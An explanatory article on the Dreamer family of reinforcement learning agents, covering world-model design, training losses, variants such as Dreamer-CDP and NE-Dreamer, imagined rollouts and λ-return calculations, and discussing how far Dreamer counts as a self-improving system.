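# Dreamer: reinforcement learning inside a learned world model, and what it means for self-improving agents

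## What a world model is, and what an improving loop can change

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement learning agents that Danijar Hafner, then at the University of Toronto and Google Brain, introduced with colleagues in 2019. Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Many agents practise only in the environment itself, such as a video game, a simulator or a workshop with a robot in it. A Dreamer agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next given the past and a chosen action, and does most of its practice on those predictions.

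Dreamer learns a world model and then improves by practising inside it, so it looks like a candidate for recursive self-improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for a system that improves both its behaviour and the process by which it improves. The paper also notes that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without any recursion. How close Dreamer comes to recursive self-improvement therefore depends on which of its parts change as it learns and which stay as people wrote them.

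### The terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a block and sees the table only through a camera. At each time step, the agent controlling the arm receives an image (an observation) and sends back a motor command (an action). A single image rarely shows everything that matters, such as whether the block is sliding or where it is once the gripper covers it. The agent therefore keeps an internal state, which is a running summary of what has happened so far. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update as $z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, where the new state $z_{t+1}$ is a function of the old state $z_t$, the last action $a_t$ and the new observation $o_{t+1}$. The policy, or actor, is the function that maps the state to an action. In Dreamer it is a neural network.

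After each action comes a reward, which for the arm could be 1 for a firm hold on the block and 0 for anything else. On a real robot this number does not arrive by itself. A person, a hand-written check or a learned success detector has to judge the attempt, as Luo and colleagues note. What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

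The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the third version of Dreamer, sets it to 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

Delayed rewards make the problem hard. If the gripper approaches at a bad angle, the grasp may not fail until forty steps later, and the reward of 0 does not show which of the forty commands was at fault. A value function, or critic, helps by estimating the return that will follow from a given state if the agent keeps to its current policy. When a movement takes the arm from a state with an estimated value of 0.6 to one with an estimated value of 0.2, the agent has evidence against that movement long before the attempt ends. The estimate holds only for the current policy, so the critic has to keep learning as the policy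 changes.

### Real trials and predicted ones

The direct way to learn is to run the policy, record what happened, adjust the policy so that actions with good returns become more likely, and repeat. This can take a very large number of attempts. On hardware, each attempt takes time, needs supervision and wears the equipment, and a person or machine has to put the block back afterwards. A half-trained policy can also break things. Oh (2026) adds in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that direct learning ties its results to one task, so the policy has to be retrained from scratch when the reward function changes. A model of how blocks and grippers move, however, stays useful when the goal changes.

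A world model lets the agent start from a situation it has actually encountered and continue using only predictions. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the process repeats for some number of steps. The resulting sequence is called an imagined rollout. Thousands of rollouts can run in parallel on one processor without disturbing any real objects. However, the policy adapts to the model's mistakes as well as to what the model gets right.

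The term "world model" is now used well beyond this sense. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a broad definition, which covers any system that predicts or generates future states, from a narrow one, which requires the model to predict what would happen if the agent took particular actions, and how good that would be. Dreamer fits the narrow definition. A model can predict recorded futures accurately without meeting it. Suppose every recording of the arm shows the gripper closing as soon as it touches the block. A video predictor fitted to those recordings could correctly forecast a successful lift from the first frame every time, yet contain no information about what happens if the gripper stays open. A policy could not learn from it that closing the gripper matters. Such a predictor captures $P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid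 h_t)$, the likely future given the history $h_t$, whereas practice inside the model requires $P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t, do(a_{t:t+H-1}))$, the likely future given that history when someone sets the actions from outside.

### Dyna and the first "World Models"

The idea of practising on a learned model predates deep learning. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, reported results with Dyna, a class of agents that apply a single learning process alternately to the real world and to a learned model of it. On a navigation task, a Dyna agent learned by trial and error while also building a model of its surroundings and planning routes with that model as it changed. The 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes a design that allows for an "ofttimes incorrect" model and runs planning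 in the background, so that planning never delays the agent's response to what it perceives. Dreamer inherits this arrangement, and DreamerV3 takes its actions in the real environment straight from the policy network, without looking ahead.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) extended the approach to agents that see images. The agent had three parts: a network that compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, a recurrent network (one that carries memory from step to step) that predicts the next list, and a very small controller that chooses actions. In a car-racing game, the controller still trained in the real game and used the model only as a source of information. The controller averaged 906 points with access to the recurrent network's memory and 632 without it.

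In their second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions, without the real game. They used *Take Cover*, a Doom scenario in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to stay alive. They first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and fitted the two networks to them, with about 6.1 million parameters in all. The predictive network also learned to predict whether the player would die at the next step, which gave the controller something to optimise. They then trained the controller, which had 1,088 parameters, by evolutionary search. In the real game it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, and the task counts as solved at 750.

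In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which works only in the model. This is model exploitation, in which a policy earns high imagined reward from errors in the world model. Ha and Schmidhuber countered it by making the predictions more random, through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, and the controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. At 1.15, its score in the model fell to 918 and its real score rose to 1,092. The controller never trained in the real game, but the experiment still depended on real scores, because the worst temperature would have looked like the best from scores in the model alone.

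The experiment also fitted its model only once, to data from random play. That was enough for dodging fireballs, but it would fail for the robot arm. Random motor commands almost never lift a block, so the model would have hardly any examples of a block in the air. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating a loop of acting, storing the results, and retraining the model and the controller, but their own experiments completed only one iteration.

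### The Dreamer cycle

In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) built their agent around that repetition and credited its basic components to Sutton. The cycle has four steps.

1. Collect experience. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer. The 2019 agent starts with five episodes of random actions.
2. Fit the world model. The agent draws 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each from the buffer and adjusts the model to predict them better. The model makes its predictions in latent states, compact summaries that it learns to extract from the images.
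3. Improve the policy on imagined rollouts. From each recorded moment in the batch, the policy and the world model produce a rollout 15 steps long. The critic learns to estimate the returns, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates. The world model stays fixed during this step.
4. Act again. The agent runs the updated policy for one episode, with some random noise on its actions, adds the result to the buffer and goes back to fitting the model.

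The 2019 agent repeats the model fitting and the imagined practice 100 times for every new episode. Each repetition starts 2,500 rollouts of 15 steps, so the policy practises on about 3.75 million imagined steps between one real episode and the next. The real episode adds only 500 decisions, but they matter more than their number suggests because they record what happens in the situations the new policy reaches, where the model has had the least data.

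Hafner and colleagues have since published three more versions. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2. The DreamerV3 paper followed in 2023, and *Nature* later published it as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4.

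| Version | Year | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 2019 | Policy training through the latent world model itself, with a critic to account for rewards beyond the end of a rollout |
| DreamerV2 | 2020 | Latent states built from discrete categories, and a rebalanced loss for learning them |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Rescaling and normalisation techniques that let one fixed set of settings serve many kinds of task |
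| Dreamer 4 | 2025 | A larger, transformer-based world model, and training from recorded video without new interaction |

Dreamer 4 departs from the cycle. It trains offline, on a fixed set of recordings, and never collects more from the environment.

### Four things a loop can change

A self-improving loop is a repeated cycle in which a system's own output becomes the means of its next improvement. The description fits the Dreamer cycle, but it leaves open what improves. Luo and colleagues sort self-improving robots by where a change lands, using a robot that keeps missing the same grasp. Adapted to an agent like Dreamer, their scheme gives four places:

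1. The policy. The arm may never produce the movement that would rescue the grasp, and training can change the network that picks its actions.
2. The world model. The model may predict that a light touch will hold the block. New contact data can correct the prediction, and the policy then practises under better conditions.
3. The data and tasks the agent practises on. The arm may be spending its attempts on grasps it already makes well. A loop can change which experience the agent collects and which goals it attempts.
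4. The learning procedure. This covers the update rules, losses, architecture and settings that turn experience into a better policy. A loop that changes them changes how the arm learns, which is also the aim of meta-learning, training across many tasks so that a new one takes less time to learn.

The original scheme has external knowledge, such as a saved recovery program that the robot can call up later, in place of data and tasks. Luo and colleagues count the choice of which attempts to collect as part of the learning procedure. For Dreamer, it makes sense to treat the data separately, because Dreamer keeps no library of saved programs and an agent can change what it practises on without changing any update rule. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes finer divisions, putting update rules and schedules on one axis and changes to what an agent can represent on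 another.

The standard Dreamer cycle changes the policy and the world model, but it affects its data only through the policy's behaviour. As the arm gets better at reaching the block, the buffer fills with close-up views of the gripper and block, but no part of the cycle selects episodes for how much the model would learn from them. The current policy and a fixed amount of noise determine where the arm goes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents built on large pretrained models, makes the same distinction between an agent whose behaviour shapes its later training data and an agent that modifies itself directly. People also choose the task and its reward. On a personal research page, Hafner lists the Dreamer papers under world models and lists objectives that would let AI "self-improve beyond human input" under a separate heading, with other papers.

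The 2019 agent's learning procedure stays fixed, with the same losses, learning rates, 15-step rollouts and 100 updates per episode throughout training. Gains can still build on one another, because a better policy reaches new situations, data from those situations improves the model, and the improved model gives the policy better practice. Luo and colleagues treat the claim that gains help later learning as separate from the claim that the learning procedure has improved, and hold that each needs its own comparison.

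## Learning the world model

The second step of the Dreamer cycle is fitting the world model, and the quality of the policy's practice depends on it. The first three Dreamer versions use the same design for this model, the recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* as part of the PlaNet agent.

PlaNet learned its model from camera images but had no policy network. Before every action, it sampled 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, used the model to predict the total reward of each, and moved its sampling towards the best 100. After ten rounds, it took the first action of the resulting sequence and searched again. On most of six simulated control tasks, PlaNet trained for 1,000 episodes and came close to D4PG, a strong agent without a world model that had trained for 100,000. But the search was slow.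 Hafner and colleagues measured 11 hours of training per million environment steps for PlaNet and about 3 for the first Dreamer, which kept PlaNet's model and replaced the search with a policy network.

### Why the state has two parts

A model of the robot arm has to remember what the camera no longer shows. It also has to allow for more than one outcome, because a grip may hold or slip. PlaNet's model therefore splits the latent state in two. The recurrent state $h_t$ is deterministic, so the same history always gives the same $h_t$. The stochastic state $z_t$ is drawn at random from a predicted distribution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first as memory and the second as uncertainty.

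Hafner and colleagues also built versions with only the deterministic part or only the stochastic part. A purely deterministic model predicts a single future for each sequence of actions, which makes its errors easy for a planner to exploit. A purely stochastic model adds noise to everything it carries forward, so it loses information after a few steps. It could in principle learn to set some of that noise to zero, but training may not find this solution.

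Both parts mattered on all six tasks, but the stochastic part mattered more, since the agent did not learn without it. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the tasks look random to the agent because the first images do not show the full state of the environment, and that the noise may also add a safety margin to the plans. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment is consistent with the second reason, since extra randomness in the model made its errors harder to exploit.

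### Following one image and one action

Suppose the gripper surrounds the block at time $t-1$ and the agent sends the command to close. In DreamerV3, the model updates its state with three networks:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

1. The sequence model $f$, a recurrent network, combines the old state with the command and outputs the new recurrent state $h_t$. The next image has not arrived yet.
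2. The dynamics predictor $p$ turns $h_t$ into probabilities for the stochastic state. If similar grasps in the replay buffer held about as often as they slipped, it should give weight to both outcomes.
3. The camera delivers the image $x_t$, which has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. The encoder $q$ combines it with $h_t$ and outputs its own probabilities, now concentrated on the outcome in the picture. The model draws $z_t$ from these.
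4. Three more networks read $h_t$ and $z_t$ together. One predicts the reward, one predicts whether the episode continues, and the decoder reconstructs the image.

"Held" and "slipped" are labels for the reader. The model doesn't receive them and must learn its own encoding of the difference.

During imagined practice there is no next image, so the model uses $\hat{z}_t$ in place of $z_t$ and carries on. Only some of the networks have work to do in a rollout:

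| Network | Input | Output | Role in an imagined rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Previous state and action | Recurrent state $h_t$ | Runs at every step |
| Dynamics predictor | $h_t$ | Predicted stochastic state $\hat{z}_t$ | Runs at every step, in place of the encoder |
| Encoder | $h_t$ and the image | Stochastic state $z_t$ | Provides the starting state only |
| Reward predictor | $h_t$ and the stochastic state | Expected reward | Runs at every step |
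| Continue predictor | $h_t$ and the stochastic state | Probability that the episode goes on | Runs at every step |
| Decoder | $h_t$ and the stochastic state | Image | Not needed |

The new image can enter the state only through the random draw of $z_t$. Hafner and colleagues designed PlaNet this way to keep the decoder from using a deterministic shortcut from the input image to its reconstruction.

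The decoder also lets people inspect the model's predictions. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3's model five frames of a maze and the actions that followed, then decoded its predictions for the next 45 frames.

### The training loss

All these networks train together on sequences from the replay buffer. In DreamerV3, they minimise a weighted sum of three losses at each step:

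$$\mathcal{L} = 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)$$

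The prediction loss is large when the model gives low probability to the image, reward or continuation flag $c_t$ that occurred. For images, it amounts to the squared difference between the decoder's pixels and the real ones. For other kinds of input, a compressing function called symlog keeps large values from dominating the loss.

The dynamics and representation losses both use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the encoder's probabilities, which take the new image into account, with the dynamics predictor's, which do not. The divergence is zero when the two agree. If the encoder gives 90% to "held" and 10% to "slipped" while the predictor gives 50% to each, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The total divergence is the sum over all the variables in the stochastic state.

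Training can close this gap by improving the predictor or by making the encoder produce states that are easier to predict. The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, separates these two effects by holding whatever is inside it fixed during training. The dynamics loss fixes the encoder's output and trains the predictor to match it, while the representation loss fixes the predictor's output and trains the encoder. The dynamics loss has a weight of 1 and the representation loss a weight of 0.1, so the effect on the predictor is ten times as strong.

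The imbalance matters most early in training, when the predictor is still inaccurate. If the encoder moved all the way towards the predictor at that stage, it would erase the difference between a held block and a slipped one, because the predictor cannot yet predict which will happen. Moving the encoder part of the way is still useful because it removes unpredictable detail that the policy does not need, and it lets the predictor draw each variable in the stochastic state independently, which is fast.

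DreamerV2 introduced an earlier form of this technique, KL balancing, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Hafner and colleagues tested it on 55 Atari games, using a scale on which random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 1. It did better than a plain KL divergence on 44 games and worse on 6. Without KL balancing, the median score fell from 1.64 to 0.84.

Even with stop-gradients, the encoder could learn a degenerate solution in which it ignores the image and produces the same state every time. The predictor would match that state perfectly, but the state would contain nothing useful. The floor of one nat, a technique known as free bits, removes the benefit of reducing the divergence to zero. Below one nat, the $\max$ returns a constant, so only the prediction loss still trains the networks.

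PlaNet and the first Dreamer used a floor of three nats. DreamerV2 needed a weaker divergence loss for Atari, where single pixels can matter, than for simulated robots. According to Hafner and colleagues, the floor and the small representation weight together made this retuning unnecessary. They also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into both sets of probabilities so that no outcome has a probability of zero, which prevents sudden spikes in the divergence.

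The divergence terms train predictions one step ahead, while a rollout chains 15 of them. A model with perfect one-step predictions would also be perfect over 15 steps, but a real network has limited capacity, and the best model for one step may not be the best for many. For PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues devised an extra loss, latent overshooting, that also trains predictions several steps ahead. It helped some other model designs, but the recurrent state-space model did not need it, and the first Dreamer left it out, although errors can still grow along a rollout.

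### From Gaussian to discrete states

In PlaNet and the first Dreamer, the stochastic state is a list of 30 numbers. The model draws each from a Gaussian, a bell curve whose centre and width it predicts. Because a Gaussian has a single peak, it is a poor fit for two separate possibilities. In *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, Wong (2026) gives the example of a choice between left and right, where a single Gaussian may centre on a middle path that does not exist.

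DreamerV2 instead uses 32 categorical variables, each with 32 classes. A sample is a string of 1,024 zeros and ones with exactly 32 ones. A variable can give half its probability to one class and half to another, with none in between.

Picking a class is a discrete step, so gradients can't pass through it. DreamerV2 handles this with straight-through gradients. It computes predictions from the chosen class, but backpropagates as though it had used the class probabilities.

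In the DreamerV2 paper, Hafner and colleagues report that categorical states did better than Gaussian ones on 42 of the 55 games and worse on 8. With Gaussian states, the median score fell from 1.64 to 1.08. They write that they do not know the reason and offer four hypotheses:

- A mixture of categorical distributions is itself categorical, so the predictor can match the whole range of states that the encoder produces. A single Gaussian cannot match a mixture of Gaussians.
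- The sparse code, with 32 ones among 1,024 positions, may help the model generalise.
- Straight-through gradients leave out a term that could make the training signal explode or vanish.
- Discrete states may suit the abrupt events in Atari games, such as entering a new room or an enemy disappearing.

The first and last explanations resemble the left-or-right argument, but these results do not distinguish them from the other two. Wong tested a related idea in a game of tag where the pursuers switch at random between chasing and intercepting. On a scale where 0 is perfect, an agent that tracked two Gaussian samples in parallel averaged −8.79, compared with −9.21 for the best single-sample agent. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the experiment did not include categorical states. The case for discrete states therefore depends more on the Atari scores than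 on any explanation of them.

### Whether to reconstruct the image

Imagined rollouts don't use the decoder's images, yet producing them takes a good part of the training time. The argument for the decoder is that the model learns poor latent states without it.

In an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time) on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the image reconstruction signal or the reward and value prediction signals from shaping DreamerV3's latent states. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction signal.

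The DreamerV2 paper reports a similar test on 55 Atari games. Without the image signal, the median score fell from 1.64 to 0.04, and scores were worse on 51 games. Without the reward signal, the median was 1.68, and scores were worse on 22 games, better on 15 and about the same on 18.

The robot arm suggests why, because its reward is a single number that stays at 0 until a grasp succeeds, so for a long time it contains almost no information about the scene. Each image supplies 12,288 numbers, and the model cannot predict them without encoding where the gripper and block are. The ablations are good evidence that the model needs a rich target besides reward. But both removed the image signal without replacing it, so they don't show whether that target has to be pixels.

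When the world model is trained to predict pixels, the loss counts every pixel equally, so a large background contributes far more to it than a small object that decides the game. Hafner and colleagues suggest that this is why DreamerV2 did poorly on *Video Pinball*, where the ball occupies one pixel.

For the first Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues tried replacing reconstruction with a contrastive objective, which trains the model to match each latent state with its own image rather than with other images in the batch. This solved about half of the control tasks, but reconstruction did better on most tasks.

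*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) comes closer. Its encoder first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers computed without random sampling. A small added network predicts the next image's embedding from the recurrent state, and the loss falls as the predicted embedding's direction gets closer to the real one's. A stop-gradient keeps the target fixed, and the predicting networks have a higher learning rate than the encoder. Both measures are meant to keep the embeddings from collapsing to a constant.

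The test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, and allowed one million steps of play. Crafter's main score gives extra weight to rare achievements, so reaching a new achievement in 1% of episodes raises the score more than improving an old one from 90% to 100%.

| Agent | Main signal for the latent states | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Reconstructing the image | 14.5 ± 1.6% | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
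| Dreamer-CDP | Predicting the next image's embedding | 16.2 ± 2.1% | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| MuDreamer | Predicting the agent's action and the value | 7.3 ± 2.6% | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| DreamerPro | Matching altered copies of an image | 4.7 ± 0.5% | Not given |
| Dreamer-CDP without its embedding loss | Reward, continuation and divergence losses only | 3.2 ± 1.2% | Not given |

The scores for Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 are too close to rank the two (p = 0.10), and Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward. Hauri and Zenke also took the DreamerV3 and DreamerPro figures from earlier publications rather than rerunning those agents. The drop to 3.2% is much clearer. It reproduces the result of DreamerV3's ablation, and replacing the pixels with a different rich target recovers the lost performance. The divergence terms also matter, since Dreamer-CDP falls to 6.3% without them.

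Two other variants from 2026 test the same idea on different tasks. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) compares features computed from the latent state with features of the current image across a batch. Training pushes matching features to correlate fully, which penalizes a state that ignores the image. It also pushes different features not to correlate at all, so that the state doesn't repeat one feature many times.

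R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 simulated control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. It did substantially better on five control tasks in which Morihira and colleagues had shrunk the important objects, in one case to a twelfth of their size. This result fits the complaint about backgrounds. R2-Dreamer took 4.4 hours to run a million steps on one control task, compared with 6.6 hours for the official DreamerV3 code and 7.0 hours for the team's own version of it.

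*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduces NE-Dreamer. Like Dreamer-CDP, it predicts the next image's embedding, but it uses a transformer, a network that can draw directly on any earlier step of a sequence. NE-Dreamer matched DreamerV3 on the control tasks and clearly beat both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer on four maze tasks that depend on memory.

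When Bredis and colleagues changed the target from the next image to the current one, nearly all of the gain disappeared. They also trained separate decoders to turn the finished models' states into pictures. In the pictures from DreamerV3, an important object appeared at one step and was missing at the next, although the scene had not changed. All the agents in this comparison had 12 million parameters, whereas DreamerV3 normally uses 200 million on such mazes, so a larger DreamerV3 might close some of the gap. Bredis and colleagues leave open whether their method can match reconstruction where fine visual detail matters.

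These results suggest that reconstruction is one of several workable targets. For each variant, researchers chose the new target, rewrote the loss, and trained new agents to test whether the change helped.

### Recurrent, transformer and diffusion models

The recurrent state-space model compresses everything it retains from the past into $h_t$, which has 8,192 units in DreamerV3's default size. Each new step takes the same amount of computation however long the episode has lasted, but once a detail is lost from $h_t$, the model cannot recover it for later predictions.

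*TransDreamer* (2022) uses a transformer to predict each state from all previous states and actions, $p(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1}, a_{1:t-1})$, instead of from a running summary. This should help when the agent needs information from much earlier, and training can process all the steps of a recorded sequence at once. An imagined rollout still has to proceed one step at a time, and each step involves a longer history than the one before.

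IRIS and STORM, two agents for Atari games, both use transformers. IRIS turns each frame into several discrete tokens and predicts the next frame one token at a time, much as a language model predicts text. Each token can depend on the ones before it, so the parts of a predicted frame are more likely to be consistent with each other than in Dreamer, which samples its variables independently. But IRIS needs many passes through the transformer to imagine a single frame. STORM represents the whole frame with one set of categorical variables, as DreamerV2 does, and needs only one pass per step.

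DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. To generate the next frame, it starts from random noise and removes the noise over several passes, guided by recent frames and actions. The policy then practises on these frames. They can keep small details, such as a ball or a distant enemy, that a compressed state might lose, but every imagined step requires several passes through a network that outputs a full image.

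More expressive predictions do not guarantee a better policy. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 scored higher than IRIS on Atari100k, which allows about two hours of play in each of 26 games. Training DreamerV3 took about a tenth of a day per game on one Nvidia A100. The comparison is not exact because earlier papers used different versions of the games.

Predicting in images also takes a lot of computation. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) compared several kinds of visual model and found that PlaNet's main advantage was fast prediction, because it can evaluate actions without generating images. The other models were too slow to run with PlaNet's original planning and training lengths. Hafner and colleagues compare DreamerV2 with SimPLe, an older agent that practises on predicted video. SimPLe needed 40 processor-days for 4 million Atari frames, while DreamerV2 needed 10 for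 200 million. The two agents differ in other ways, so image prediction accounts for only part of that gap.

The faster the world model runs, the more the policy can practise. DreamerV2 learned each game from 468 billion imagined states but only 50 million real inputs. If each imagined step took ten times as long, the agent would get a tenth of the practice in the same time, and any gain in prediction accuracy would have to make up for the loss.

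NE-Dreamer, by Bredis and colleagues, avoids part of this trade-off. Its transformer helps train the latent states, but the recurrent model still produces the rollouts, so practice still takes little compute. Without the transformer, performance collapsed on all four maze tasks. Dreamer 4 goes further and replaces the recurrent model with a video transformer.

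## Training a policy on imagined rollouts

During imagined practice, training changes only the policy and the critic. If it also changed the world model, it could raise the predicted return by making the predictions more optimistic, without changing the agent's behaviour.

### One training step

In DreamerV3, one step of policy training runs as follows.

1. The agent draws 16 recorded sequences of 64 steps from the replay buffer, and the encoder turns them into 1,024 latent states. For the robot arm, some of these show the gripper above an empty table and others show it halfway through a grasp.
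2. From each state, the actor chooses an action and the world model predicts the next state. This repeats 15 times.
3. At every imagined state, the reward predictor estimates the reward, the continue predictor estimates the chance that the attempt is still going, and the critic estimates the return from there on.
4. The agent combines these numbers into a target for each state, working backwards from the end of the rollout.
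5. The critic moves its estimates towards the targets. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that did better than the critic expected, and less likely to repeat the others.

A fifteen-step rollout may be too short to cover a whole grasp. But rollouts start from every point in the recorded attempts, so the policy learns the approach, the grip and the lift separately. The critic links these stages through its value estimates, which rise first for states just before a successful lift, then for the states that lead to those, and so on back to the start.

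Imagined rollouts also suit the critic better than stored experience does. Older versions of the policy chose the actions in the replay buffer, so the rewards that followed reflect how the agent used to behave. In an imagined rollout, the current policy chooses every action. DreamerV3 also gives its critic some recorded rewards, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for imagined ones, because some rewards are hard for the model to predict.

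### Imagined steps per real step

The amount of imagined practice depends on the replay ratio, which is the number of replayed steps the agent trains on for each new real step it collects. If every replayed step starts a rollout, the number of imagined steps per new real step is the replay ratio times the rollout length.

The 2019 agent replays 250,000 steps for every episode of 500 decisions, a ratio of 500, so with 15-step rollouts it imagines 7,500 steps per decision. Each decision lasts for two steps of the simulator, so the figure per simulator step is 3,750. The same calculation works for the later agents:

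| Agent and benchmark | Replay ratio | Imagined steps per real decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019), control tasks | 500 | 7,500 |
| DreamerV2, Atari | 625 | 9,375 |
| DreamerV3, Atari and Minecraft | 32 | 480 |
| DreamerV3, Atari100k | 128 | 1,920 |
| DreamerV3, control tasks | 512 | 7,680 |

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trains on 48 billion imagined steps over 100 million real ones, even though its ratio there looks low. Hafner and colleagues chose the ratio for each benchmark to suit the number of real steps allowed, and the agent does not adjust it. In their tests on Crafter and one other task, higher ratios let the agent learn from less real experience but required more computation.

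### Working out a λ-return

The target in step 4 is a λ-return (lambda-return). It has to settle how far to rely on the rewards in the rollout and how far on the critic's estimate of what comes later. With the index convention of the DreamerV2 paper, and with $c_t$ as the predicted chance that the episode continues, the definition is

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big], \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

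Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action taken in state $t$, and $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's value for the next state. The last state, $T$, has no action after it, so its target is the critic's estimate.

Take a rollout with three states and two actions. The gripper closes on the block and earns nothing, then lifts it and earns 1. The critic values the three states at 1.5, 2 and 2. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\lambda$ be 0.5, and suppose the episode is certain to continue. Working backwards:

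$$R^\lambda_3 = 2$$

$$R^\lambda_2 = 1 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2) = 2.8$$

$$R^\lambda_1 = 0 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2.8) = 2.16$$

The advantage of an action is its target minus the critic's value for the state where the agent took it:

| | State 1 (close) | State 2 (lift) | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | – |
| Critic's value | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| λ-return | 2.16 | 2.8 | 2 |
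| Advantage | 0.66 | 0.8 | – |

The first target is an average of two estimates. Looking one step ahead and then relying on the critic gives $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Looking two steps ahead gives $0 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 2 = 2.52$. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 weights them equally, which gives 2.16. Any error in the critic carries into the short estimate, while the long one depends more on the model's predicted rewards and on the chance events of a single rollout. The first three versions of Dreamer set $\lambda$ to 0.95, which would put the first target at about 2.48, close to the long estimate.

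The continue predictor matters when an episode might end early. If the model predicted a 50% chance that the episode would continue after the first action, the first target would fall by half, to 1.08.

The later DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 papers print $v_t$ in place of $v_{t+1}$. Taken literally, that formula would give 1.935 for the first target.

### What the critic and the actor do with the numbers

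The critic's estimates for the first two states, 1.5 and 2, are below their targets of 2.16 and 2.8, so training raises both. In the first two versions of Dreamer, the loss is half the squared error, or about 0.22 for the first state and 0.32 for the second. The third state adds no loss because its target is the critic's own output.

The targets contain the critic's predictions, so they change whenever the critic changes, which can make training unstable. The 2019 agent needed no safeguard against this, but DreamerV2 computes the targets with an older copy of the critic, which it refreshes every 100 updates. DreamerV3 uses the current critic but adds a loss that keeps its predictions near those of a copy whose weights are a moving average of the critic's past weights.

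The actor's update is easiest to follow in the form DreamerV3 uses. For each action, the loss is

$$-(R^\lambda_t - v_t)\,\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action. Both advantages are positive, so both actions become more likely, and the lift gets a slightly stronger push than the close. Suppose the policy had chosen between closing and waiting with equal probability. One update with a step size of 1, far larger than any real agent uses, would raise the probability of closing from 50% to about 66%. The same update for the lift, starting from the same odds, would take it to about 69%.

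Subtracting the critic's value makes the update depend on whether an action did better than expected. The returns are positive, so without the subtraction both actions would have had positive weights even if they had been worse than the policy's usual choice. The subtraction also reduces noise in the update.

### Four versions of the actor's update

The world model, the critic and the policy are all neural networks, so the 2019 agent differentiated through them instead of using advantages. The predicted return depends on the imagined states, which depend on the actions. Following this chain backwards shows how a slightly different action would have changed the return.

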